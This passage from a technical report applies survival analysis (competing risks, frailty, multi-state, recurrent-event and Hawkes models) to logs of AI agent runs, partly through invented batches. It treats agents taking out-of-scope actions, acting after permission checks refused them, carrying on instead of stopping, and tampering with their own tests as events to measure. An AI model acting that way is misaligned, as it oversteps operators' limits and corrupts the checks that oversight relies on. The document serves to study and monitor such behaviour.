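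Their training method needs a change before anyone applies it to agents. They pick a random landmark from each patient's observation window and give the network only the history before it. If that window ends at the event, patients whose event comes early are overrepresented at early landmarks. Suppose half of all runs end at step 20 and half at step 200. All of them are still going at step 10, and half will end by step 20. But step 10 is ten times as likely to be the landmark for a run that ends at step 20 as for one that ends at step 200, so about 91% of the training examples at step 10 would end by step 20. Using the same fixed landmarks for every run avoids this.

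TRACER did best where patients had long histories. In data on 70,372 intensive-care patients, it ranked patients by their risk of sepsis far better than a cause-specific Cox model. But the Cox model was not given the sequence of measurements, so some of the advantage may come from the extra data. A fairer comparison would give the Cox model landmark summaries, such as the latest value and recent trend.

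The paper doesn't give a minimum number of events. Its data sets range from 27,929 cases of sepsis to 29 liver transplants. TRACER scored well on the transplants too, but if the test set held a fifth of the patients, that score is based on only about six events. For heart attacks, with 62 events, TRACER was barely better than Cox at ranking patients and much worse than the older DeepHit.

Networks like TRACER share most of their layers between event types, so patterns learned from common events can improve predictions of rare ones. Sharing layers helps only if similar signs precede both. For example, training on thousands of completed tasks may do little to help a network predict a break-in.

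Developers also often give rare events more weight in training, as Ries and Seth do, which can distort the forecast. In block 1 of the invented data, counting each of the 20 out-of-scope actions three times would raise the estimated hazard from 20/1,000 (2%) to 60/1,040 (5.8%). The weighting may help the network detect the event, but the analyst then has to correct the probabilities.

Medical statisticians have long used a rough rule of about ten events per coefficient for simple regression models. The invented batch has 59 out-of-scope actions, which by that rule is enough for five or six coefficients in the hazard model for that event. Task difficulty, errors so far, context length and a simple time trend would use most of them.

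## Whether risk rises or falls as a run goes on

A time trend in a hazard model describes whether agents become safer or riskier the longer they work. The trend matters most when an operator forecasts risk for runs longer than any in the logs, because there are no data to correct it with.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

If the hazard is the same at every moment, survival declines exponentially, S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard. The Weibull curve adds one more number, the shape k, which lets the hazard change over time:

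S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

Here s sets the time scale. If k = 1, the hazard stays at 1/s and the curve is exponential again. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for an aging machine.

Suppose that half of all runs have failed by step 200, the longest budget the operator has tried, and that failure is the only event type. The three shapes then give these chances of no failure:

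| Shape | By step 20 | By step 200 | By step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| Rising hazard, k = 1.5 | 98% | 50% | 0.4% |

An operator who knows only the success rate at 200 steps can't tell whether the agent's chance of getting through 800 steps is one in five, as with the falling hazard, or about one in 250, as with the rising one. For 99% reliability, the agent can run for about 12 steps with the rising hazard, 3 with the constant one, and less than one with the falling one. A log with the step of each failure would help the operator choose a curve up to step 200, but the operator still couldn't tell from it whether the same curve continues to step 800.

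### How a mixture of runs imitates a falling hazard

Suppose another invented batch of 1,000 runs is half easy tasks, with a failure hazard of 0.02 at every step, and half hard tasks, with a hazard of 0.20. At step 1, the pooled hazard is 0.11. After ten steps, about 409 of the 500 easy runs are still going, but only 54 of the hard ones. The pooled hazard at step 11 is therefore

(409 × 0.02 + 54 × 0.20) / (409 + 54) ≈ 0.04

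The pooled hazard has fallen by more than half, although no run's hazard changed. The runs with the highest hazard leave the risk set first, so the remaining runs look increasingly safe. Statisticians call unobserved differences in hazard between runs "frailty".

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives examples from other fields. Released convicts reoffend less often as the years pass, but each one's risk could be constant if some have reformed and others never will. Tomato prices fall during a market day because the best tomatoes sell first, but an anthropologist watching the prices might think that tomatoes spoil within hours.

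The pooled hazard is still the right forecast for some purposes. If a run has lasted ten steps and nobody knows how hard its task is, its chance of failing at the next step is about 4%, because lasting ten steps is evidence that the task is easy. But an operator who thinks each run's risk of failure falls over time may make bad decisions.

For example, the operator might consider splitting a 20-step job into two fresh runs of ten steps. If hazards fell within runs, this would be a mistake, since each restart would return the agent to the dangerous early steps. In the mixed batch, 46% of runs last ten steps and 34% last 20. Squaring 46% suggests that both short runs would succeed only 21% of the time. But both belong to the same task, so the chance that both succeed is

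½ × (0.98^20 + 0.80^20) = 0.34

This is the same as for one long run, so splitting the job changes nothing.

Vaupel and Yashin warn that randomized experiments don't protect against this kind of error. Suppose the operator randomly gives half the runs a new prompt that cuts the hazard on hard tasks from 0.20 to 0.10. At step 1, the pooled hazard is 0.06 with the prompt and 0.11 without it. By step 11, it is 0.044 with the prompt and 0.041 without it, because the prompt has kept more of the hard runs going. This makes the prompt look slightly harmful. The share of runs with no failure by step 20 correctly shows the benefit: 39% with the prompt and 34% without it.

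### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The dispute over AI agents concerns METR's data on how success declines with task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that each model typically attempts a task eight times and that every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines.

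Ord's half-life theory of May 2025 assumes a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In one check, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to 15 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of up to 59 minutes. The ratio of those two lengths is 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise.

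A constant hazard fits the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability. He added that a mix of easier and harder tasks could produce a falling hazard for AI agents in the same way.

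Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model (0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. He interpreted this as a falling hazard, with people much less likely than AI agents to fail once they have survived the first few minutes. He also acknowledged that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data, and that the Weibull curve fit no better overall than METR's, since each fit better for seven models.

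In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard falls, because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A falling hazard greatly changes forecasts of high reliability. The Weibull curve gives a task length for 99% success that is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's, and Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right.

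*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, suggests that risk rises as a run goes on. The model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If the hazard were constant, it would succeed on 0.758^4, or 33.0%, of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their early errors. As evidence, it reports that another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. But an agent that fails that early has had little time to build up errors. A simpler explanation is that the long tasks were harder from the start, which is again a difference between tasks.

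### What a success curve cannot show

In November 2026, Zhao turned Ord's footnote into a proof. In his model, a task that takes a human t minutes has a chance of success

p = exp[−Z × (t/s)^k]

where Z is the task's frailty and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. METR's curve is the average of p over all tasks of the same length. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, given a suitable spread of Z. When β is below 1, as it is for nearly all the models in METR's newer data, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. A more accurate curve wouldn't help.

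He also simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, and fitted a single Weibull curve to the pooled results. The curve's shape parameter was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading models. So Hamilton's estimates could arise even if Ord's original theory were true of every task.

### A test that uses repeated runs

Zhao's way out is to look at pairs of runs on the same task. If the two runs are independent once the task is given, the chance that both succeed is p squared:

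p² = exp[−2Z × (t/s)^k] = exp[−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k]

The second step moves the 2 inside the bracket, where it becomes 2^(1/k). The result is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a scale where each unit doubles the task length, the curve for pairs is the single-run curve shifted 1/k units toward shorter tasks. A shift of one unit means the hazard is constant. A larger shift means it falls during the run, and a smaller shift means it rises.

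In the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same task both lasted ten steps as often as one run lasted 20. This is a shift of one doubling, so the test correctly indicates a constant hazard within each task, even though the pooled hazard falls.

If the hazard is constant, halving it doubles every time horizon. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, halving the hazard at all times multiplies each horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. In the web version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord mistakenly claims that the horizons double whatever the survival curve.

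Agreement between two runs of the same task helps show how the hazard changes during a run. For tasks at a model's 50% horizon and a curve with β = 0.8, both runs succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. A hazard that rises steeply within each task can produce a gently sloping curve across tasks only if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, in which case two runs of the same task will usually end the same way.

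Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, grouped the runs in METR's data by model and task, and found that in 83% of groups, all the runs ended alike. A standard statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60%.

Part of the test does not depend on the Weibull curve. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the shift is at least one at every length. An estimate clearly below one is therefore evidence against both a falling and a constant hazard, although his estimator still assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic.

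### What METR's data show under Zhao's test

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1, so he found no evidence of a falling hazard. Hazards could still be falling, because many of the intervals include 1.

For frontier models, which he defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below one, which suggests a rising hazard:

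| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, pairs from different batches gave an estimate of 0.30 with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54, so k would be about 3. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the interval was 0.28 to 1.05, which is consistent with a constant hazard. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one doesn't independently confirm the older.

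The estimates for rising hazards depend on several assumptions that Zhao couldn't check:

- Runs of the same task must be independent given the task. Runs started together may fail together because of a server fault, which would make the hazard look as if it rises. Comparing different batches removes only the correlation within a batch.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks.
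- The choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort that spread, as it could if METR had rerun the hard long tasks more often.
- A two-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

The human times are another weak point. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Random error in the human times would raise the estimated shift and so hide a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result disappears for all six models Zhao could test, whether the analysis includes only timed tasks or only tasks with estimated times. He suggests two possible causes, error in the human times and a mix of tasks that changes with task length, but couldn't confirm either.

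His argument against inferring a falling hazard from METR's curve is much stronger than his evidence for a rising one. The argument is algebraic, and one example of a mixture is enough to make it. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint and depends on all the assumptions above. Even if all of them except the prefix assumption hold, the evidence could also mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human time does, without any run becoming riskier as it goes on.

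Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, followed by a steady climb. Human minutes therefore measure difficulty for an AI agent unevenly. A success curve plotted against human minutes would suggest a very low hazard between minutes 2 and 30 and a higher one later, regardless of how risk changes during a run.

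Zhao proposes separating the explanations by running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task. A researcher could define versions of an eight-hour programming project that end at the one-hour, two-hour and four-hour milestones. If 80% of runs succeed on the two-hour version and 60% on the four-hour version, a quarter of the runs that would have passed the two-hour milestone fail before the four-hour one. Using a single task removes differences between tasks, and many repeats at each length would show whether the hazard changes. Inserting errors at chosen points would also show how well agents recover. The comparison would be fair only if an agent worked on the first two hours in the same way whether or not it knew that more was coming.

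### What carries over to step logs with several event types

The dispute concerns only failure, with time measured by how long tasks take humans. METR's success data don't record when in a run an agent failed, so neither of the shape values, Hamilton's 0.6 or Zhao's 3, belongs in a model of risk per step. Operators have to estimate the shape from their own logs.

Because step logs record each run at every step until it ends, the analyst doesn't have to treat a short task as the beginning of a long one. The risk of each event type can also change over time in its own way. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models a language model's answers like this, measuring time in tokens. It treats correct and incorrect answers as competing events with separate time effects, and answers unfinished at the token limit as censored. If wrong answers tended to come later than right ones, a higher token limit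 would produce more right answers but also a larger share of wrong ones among finished answers.

Frailty remains a problem even when the hazard curve is flexible. The hazard model in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has a separate effect for each step, so it doesn't require choosing a Weibull shape, but those effects can still fall because the riskiest runs have already ended. If the log contains several runs of each task, the analyst can add a task term to each event type's part of the multinomial logit. The time trend then describes a given task much better, though runs of that task may still differ in unrecorded ways.

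Zhao's shift works for event-free survival if a task's frailty multiplies the total hazard by the same factor at all times. It doesn't work for the cumulative incidence of out-of-scope actions, because that also depends on how many runs the other events have removed.

With competing events, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a rising hazard. Suppose that at each step, easy tasks have a 20% hazard of ending harmlessly and a 0.1% hazard of an out-of-scope action, while for hard tasks these hazards are 2% and 1% respectively. In an equal mix, the pooled hazard of an out-of-scope action rises from 0.55% at step 1 to about 0.9% at step 11, because most easy runs have ended by then and most of the remaining runs are hard.

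Selection could explain part of the rise in the invented batch of bug-fixing runs, where the out-of-scope hazard was 2% in block 1 and 4% in block 2. If each run's hazard had stayed constant, we would expect about 20 events per block across all 1,000 runs. Even if the 700 event-free runs accounted for all 20 expected events in block 2, their average hazard would be only 20/700, or 2.9%. Selection therefore explains less than half of the rise. The rest could be a real increase within runs, or chance, since block 2 had only 24 out-of-scope actions.

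Mixing runs with different risks also makes it harder to judge the effect of a fix. Vaupel and Yashin point out that in a mixed population, removing one cause of death can change the observed death rate from another, even if the two are independent for each person. If test tampering were most common on the hardest tasks and the operator stopped it, more runs on those tasks would continue. The observed out-of-scope hazard could then rise even though no run had become more likely to go out of scope.

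The shape of the hazard matters less for a forecast once other events have ended most runs. In the invented batch, 21% of runs are event-free after block 3, when the risk of an out-of-scope action has reached 6.9%. Adding a fourth block would raise that risk to 7.3% if the hazard fell back to 2%, 8.0% if it stayed at 5%, and 9.0% if it doubled to 10%. On the hard tasks, where 43% of runs are still going, the same three hazards give 9.2%, 10.5% and 12.6%. Operators will most often need to extrapolate on hard tasks, where the unknown shape matters most, because long budgets are most useful there.

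## Modelling repeated events and their order

Every model so far follows a run only until its first event. Run 412 in the invented data includes a refused out-of-scope attempt and a failed request to stop, but a first-event table records only "censored at step 200".

First-event analysis also ignores what happens after the first event. An agent that writes to a forbidden server at step 40 might undo the change at step 45, or it might write to ten more servers by step 100, but the table would have the same entry for both runs. Bouke audited 22 incidents, and the reports on 13 of them describe agents that carried on instead of stopping or escalating.

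Multi-state models suit questions about the order of events, and recurrent-event models suit questions about how many occur. Hawkes processes are useful when one event seems to trigger others soon afterwards.

### Multi-state models

In a multi-state model, each run has a current state and a hazard for every transition it can make from that state. Competing risks are the simplest case, with a single starting state and one final state for each event type. The general form of the Aalen-Johansen estimator covers any number of states.

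Suppose we return to the second invented batch, the one with three blocks of steps, and add whether a permission check has refused an out-of-scope attempt. A run then has four possible states:

```
no refusal yet ──→ after a refusal
      └──────┬──────────┘
             ├──→ out-of-scope effect
             └──→ any other first event
```

The table gives the transition hazards, meaning the share of runs in one state that move to another during the block. We assume each run makes at most one move per block to keep the arithmetic short.

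| Move | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal → after a refusal | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 54 of 510 (10.6%) | – |
| No refusal → effect | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 510 (2.9%) | 6 of 210 (2.9%) |
| No refusal → other event | 280 of 1,000 (28.0%) | 189 of 510 (37.1%) | 99 of 210 (47.1%) |
| After a refusal → effect | – | 9 of 90 (10.0%) | 9 of 90 (10.0%) |
| After a refusal → other event | – | 27 of 90 (30.0%) | 36 of 90 (40.0%) |

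The probability of a path is the product of its moves. For a run that meets a refusal in block 1, keeps working through block 2 and takes an out-of-scope action in block 3, it is

0.105 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.0063

Two other paths also reach an effect after a refusal, and the three together have a probability of 2.3%. The paths with no refusal add 4.6%, which gives the same 6.9% total as before. So a third of the out-of-scope risk comes from runs that a permission check had already stopped once.

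The model also improves the forecast for a live run. After block 1, the risk of an out-of-scope effect by the end of block 3 was 7% for any run still going. It is 16% if the run has had a refusal and 5.4% if it hasn't.

The split also explains most of the rise in the pooled hazard from 2% to 4% to 5%. Among runs with no earlier refusal, the hazard rose only from 2.0% to 2.9% and then stayed there. The rest of the rise comes from the growing share of runs with an earlier refusal, which made up 15% of the risk set in block 2 and 30% in block 3.

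This model assumes that the hazard depends only on the current state and the time in the run. A run with a refusal in block 1 has the same hazard in block 3 as one with a refusal in block 2, and a run with five refusals has the same hazard as a run with one. If that seems wrong, the analyst can let the hazard depend on the time since the refusal (a semi-Markov model) or add a state for two or more refusals. But only 18 effects followed a refusal in this batch, which leaves little data to divide further.

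A multi-state model can also include recoveries, as moves back to an earlier state. Bouke notes that a multi-state version of his model could treat an agent's decision to stop after an out-of-scope effect as a move out of the "effect" state. Agents often recover from ordinary errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of web and computer-use agents and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help. On the web tasks, the agents fixed only 66 of 201.

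To count recoveries, the analyst needs a rule for when one error ends and another begins. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts as one error until the agent recovers, and count any recurrence after that as a new error. They found 172 recoveries in which the agent gave no sign of noticing the error, so a log that recorded only the recoveries the agent acknowledged would miss about a quarter of them. They count errors still unresolved at the end of the log as not recovered. A multi-state model would instead treat such a run as censored in the "error" state, or treat the end of the run as a transition out of that state.

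### Counting events that recur

Some events, such as failed tool calls, happen too often for each occurrence to have its own state. Recurrent-event models instead keep a run in the risk set after every event.

The Andersen–Gill model, from 1982, is a Cox model in which each event of a given type has the same baseline hazard:

h(t | history) = h_0(t) × exp[β·x(t)]

The covariates x(t) can include the number of earlier events. This model is suitable when the fifth event is much like the first, as it may be with network timeouts. The covariates usually don't explain all of the dependence between events in the same run, so the standard errors should be clustered by run.

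The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model, from 1981, has a separate baseline for the first event, the second and so on, and a run enters the risk set for its second event only after its first. The analyst can also restart the clock after each event and model the time between events. The model suits refused attempts, because running into a permission check gives the agent new information. The later baselines are estimated from few runs, so analysts usually pool all events beyond the third or fourth.

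Neither model gives the expected number of events per run, because runs end. Ghosh and Lin published a method for this in 2000, for patients who can have repeated illnesses but can also die. In discrete time, the expected number of events by time t is

M(t) = S(0)·r(1) + S(1)·r(2) + … + S(t−1)·r(t)

where r(u) is the average number of events at time u among runs still going and S is the probability that the run hasn't ended. Suppose that the agents in the second invented batch make 0.15 refused attempts per run in each block, and that every first event really does stop the run. The expected number is then 0.15 × (1 + 0.70 + 0.42), or 0.32 per run. Filing finished runs under censoring would give 0.45, which is the Kaplan–Meier mistake in another form. Like cumulative incidence, M(t) also falls if runs simply end sooner.

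Researchers first applied these methods to AI in studies of self-driving cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modeled disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode because its technology fails or the test driver takes over. Waymo and Cruise had about one per 10,000 miles. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) used the same kind of data to plan reliability tests.

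Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reexamined the California records for December 2017 to November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's fell by 2%, but its monthly counts varied twice as much as counts of independent events would. With the standard error adjusted for this, the decline was indistinguishable from zero. Such extra variation can mean that events cluster, or that the fleet and its routes changed from month to month.

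Pan and colleagues also describe a 2024 model of a car's perception software. The model gives each module its own error rate, plus an extra rate triggered by errors in other modules. In a simulator with planted errors, it fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent. Nobody has published a field log from AI agents that records the exposure and context needed for the same analysis.

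### The Hawkes process

The general form of this idea is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Its intensity, the current rate of an event given everything logged so far, is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × exp[−β(t − t_i)]

The baseline μ is the rate with no recent incidents. The sum runs over all earlier incidents, which occurred at times t_i. Each incident immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at rate β. The excitation kernel is α × exp(−βu), where u is the time since the incident. Other kernels are possible, but the exponential is the easiest to compute.

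Take an invented agent with a baseline of 0.02 incidents per minute, a jump of 0.05 and a decay of 0.1. Just after its first incident, the rate is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. If nothing else happens, the rate ten minutes later is

0.02 + 0.05 × exp(−1) = 0.038

If a second incident occurs five minutes after the first, its jump adds to what remains of the first jump, raising the rate to 0.10.

The chance of at least one more incident within ten minutes of the first is 40%, compared with 18% for a run with no incidents so far. The 40% is 1 − exp(−0.516), where 0.516 is the total intensity over those ten minutes.

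The area under the kernel, α/β, is the branching ratio, which is the expected number of further incidents that each incident triggers directly. Here it is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Each of those triggers half an incident in turn, so every baseline incident leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two incidents in total, counting itself. The long-run rate is therefore

0.02 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

With a branching ratio of one or more, there is no stable long-run rate, and the expected rate keeps growing.

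The rate in a fresh run takes time to reach 0.04. Averaged over all such runs, it starts at 0.02 and is about 0.033 after 20 minutes. Excitation is therefore another way risk can rise during a run, even with a constant baseline.

With several event types, each type has its own intensity:

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ φ_ij(t − t_n)

The sum runs over all earlier incidents n, where j is the type of incident n and φ_ij is the kernel for its effect on type i. The effect is called self-excitation when i and j are the same and cross-excitation when they differ, as when a false belief about a file leads to a command on the wrong file.

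The intensities also give the type of the next event. If an event happens at time t, the probability that it is of type i is

λ_i(t) / [the sum of all the intensities at t]

Suppose we split the invented agent's baseline into 0.015 for false beliefs and 0.005 for invalid actions, and a false belief adds 0.02 to its own rate and 0.03 to the rate of invalid actions. When there have been no recent incidents, an incident has a 25% chance of being an invalid action. Just after a false belief, both rates are 0.035, so an incident is equally likely to be either type. After ten minutes without another incident, the chance that an incident at that point is an invalid action falls to 42%.

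To forecast the next event over a longer period, we put these changing intensities into the cumulative incidence formula. In the ten minutes after the false belief, there is a 19% chance that the next incident is an invalid action, a 21% chance that it is another false belief, and a 60% chance that no incident occurs. Without the false belief, the chance that the next incident is an invalid action would be 4.5%.

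### Tests on agent logs

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether incident history improves forecasts for real agents. The version of 17 November 2026 compares Hawkes models, on two archived data sets, with baselines that use the same contextual information but ignore earlier incidents.

AgentLogs consists of coding-agent sessions from GitHub. Yan and colleagues kept 163 sessions from five repositories. These sessions contained 111 state errors (false claims about the project or its environment) and 50 action errors (invalid actions). They fitted the models to 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which had 52 incidents.

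ODCV-Bench gives agents tasks in which their goals conflict with their constraints. The data cover 950 runs by 12 models, with 9,017 scored decisions. The logs have no timestamps for individual steps, so time is measured in decisions. The predicted event is an ordinary failed tool call, caused by something like a missing argument or an unknown tool. It happened in 270 decisions.

| Test | Gain from history | 90% interval |
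|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, time of incidents | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, time and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are differences in log likelihood on held-out data, measured in nats. A gain of one nat means the Hawkes model assigned the observed outcomes about 2.7 times the probability that the baseline did. The gain of 15.3 nats over the 52 incidents is roughly a 34% improvement per incident. The ODCV-Bench gain of 38 nats is about a 15% improvement per failure.

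In the model fitted to all the ODCV-Bench data, one failure adds about 0.075 to the failure rate per tool call at the next decision, 0.046 at the one after and 0.024 at the third. This increase is large, given that only 3% of all decisions failed, but brief.

The intervals understate the uncertainty in the AgentLogs result. Only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, and only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one. The model fits 80 history weights, 16 for each repository, to just 109 incidents, although a penalty shrinks the weights towards zero. The Hawkes model did slightly worse than the baseline on c:geo, a repository whose training data had no action errors.

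Yan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory. They had earlier tried a different split of the same AgentLogs sessions, with 26 test sessions and 20 incidents. The joint gain there was 5.8 nats (95% interval −0.5 to 14.4), and the gain for timing alone was 1.9 nats (−2.1 to 6.5). They moved to the larger test set after exploring these data. They did not adjust their intervals for that exploration or for errors in the provisional labels, and they left out any session with an action or claim they couldn't classify.

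In a live forecast, an operator can update the intensity only after detecting an error, and much of the short-lived increase may be over by then. The AgentLogs analysis avoids this delay by dating each error to when it occurred, even if the evidence for it came later.

### Hard sessions or errors that breed errors

Incidents can cluster because one error causes the next, but also because of frailty, since hard sessions have more incidents. A Hawkes model that fits the clustering is therefore not enough to show that one error causes the next.

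Suppose half of a set of invented sessions have a constant rate of 0.01 incidents per minute and the other half have a constant rate of 0.07. The average is 0.04, the same as the long-run rate of the Hawkes example. If a session has an incident at the very start, the chance that it has the higher rate is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.01), or 87.5%, and its expected rate rises to 0.0625. After ten minutes without another incident, the expected rate falls to 0.058. The expected rate rises after an incident and then declines, as in a Hawkes process, even though no incident affects any other.

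A recent error is a warning sign whether errors cause further errors or the task is just hard, so the explanation may not matter for a forecast under unchanged conditions. It matters much more for deciding what to do, because correcting the first error prevents others if errors cause further errors, but if the task is just hard, the agent will probably keep making mistakes.

Yan and colleagues use their model to decide when a person should take over from the AI, assuming that checking an agent's work weakens excitation. In simulations that started with the AI in control, raising the strength of excitation from 0.5 to 1.5 times its standard value increased the share of time the person was in control from 0.9% to 73.6%. An operator who mistook difficulty for excitation could therefore add a lot of supervision that does little good.

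One way to separate the explanations is to check whether the time since the last incident affects the risk of another. If the clustering comes from frailty, with each session having its own constant rate, the forecast depends only on the number of incidents so far and the time elapsed, not on whether the last incident was two minutes ago or twenty. A fair test would give the baseline both the incident count and the elapsed time. Yan and colleagues gave their baseline the session's age but not its incident count, so their gains don't rule out frailty. They list hidden task difficulty among the possible causes of clustering.

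Even the slowest component of their AgentLogs model loses 96% of its effect within ten minutes, so the gain must come mostly from incidents in quick succession. A fixed difference between sessions explains these less well, but a difficult stretch within a session would explain them just as well as excitation.

The ODCV-Bench results are weak evidence of frailty. Including history improved the fit by 12 nats when all the data were used for fitting, but by 38 nats on held-out combinations of model and scenario. An extra term usually helps more on the data used to fit it. The gain was probably larger on held-out combinations because the baseline had no information about how often they fail, and early failures in a run supplied that information.

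Problems also cluster across sessions, which suggests that errors building up in an agent's context are not the only cause. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. These problems persisted across adjacent sessions in the same repository. If a new session starts with an empty context, earlier mistakes can't affect it through that context. The cause could be something the sessions share, such as an awkward codebase or a demanding developer, or it could be a bad edit left behind by the first session.

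Experiments can avoid this problem by inserting errors deliberately. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each answer as an update to the previous total, so carrying forward a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

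Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The task was otherwise the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Even some very large models that were almost perfect after an error-free history got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

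The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models didn't refer to their earlier answers when reasoning. Ignoring earlier answers works for a sum, which a model can recalculate from the start, but an agent that has overwritten a file can't avoid the consequences by reasoning again. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence that earlier mistakes caused later ones, because they looked only at failed runs and searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes.

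Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted arithmetic errors to teach them to correct themselves. The training failed, which the paper attributes to this mismatch. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a design closer to agent work. It intercepts an agent's first tool call and changes one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester, so that the agent receives a real but wrong result and has to notice the problem itself.

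An error can affect later steps through the agent's record of what happened or through the state of the world, and a Hawkes kernel does not distinguish these two routes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze agents at 319 points where a wrong value was already in place, edited the record, and let two other models continue from each point.

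The models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note about the mistake, compared with 51% when given a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. This suggests that errors do not cause harm only through the record, since cleaning it should then have helped.

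*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and that the wording of the failed call drives this more than the error message does. This points to a similar trade-off, because clearing the context removes the wording that prompts the repetition but also the explanation of what went wrong.

So errors can cause further errors, at least in some models and tasks, but none of these experiments shows how much of the clustering in AgentLogs or ODCV-Bench is caused by earlier errors. To find out, a researcher could save an agent's state partway through a task, restore it many times, plant an error in a random half of the copies, and compare the rates of later incidents in the two halves. The difference would estimate the causal part of the kernel. Restoring a state accurately enough seems feasible. Pakhomov and colleagues checked 200 saved states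 on one benchmark and 20 on another, and every restored copy ended in the same state as the original when both followed the same script.

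## Dependence between event types and between runs when agents adapt

In the second invented batch, agents tampered with their tests in 11.3% of runs, so the operator might want to make the tests read-only. That would stop agents from editing them but could change how often agents go out of scope, depending on what they do instead. The operator can't find out whether it would by collecting more logs from runs with editable tests.

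### What the log determines

Lindqvist shows that the probability of the observed data splits into one factor per event type, so an analyst can estimate each type's hazard separately without assuming that the types are independent.

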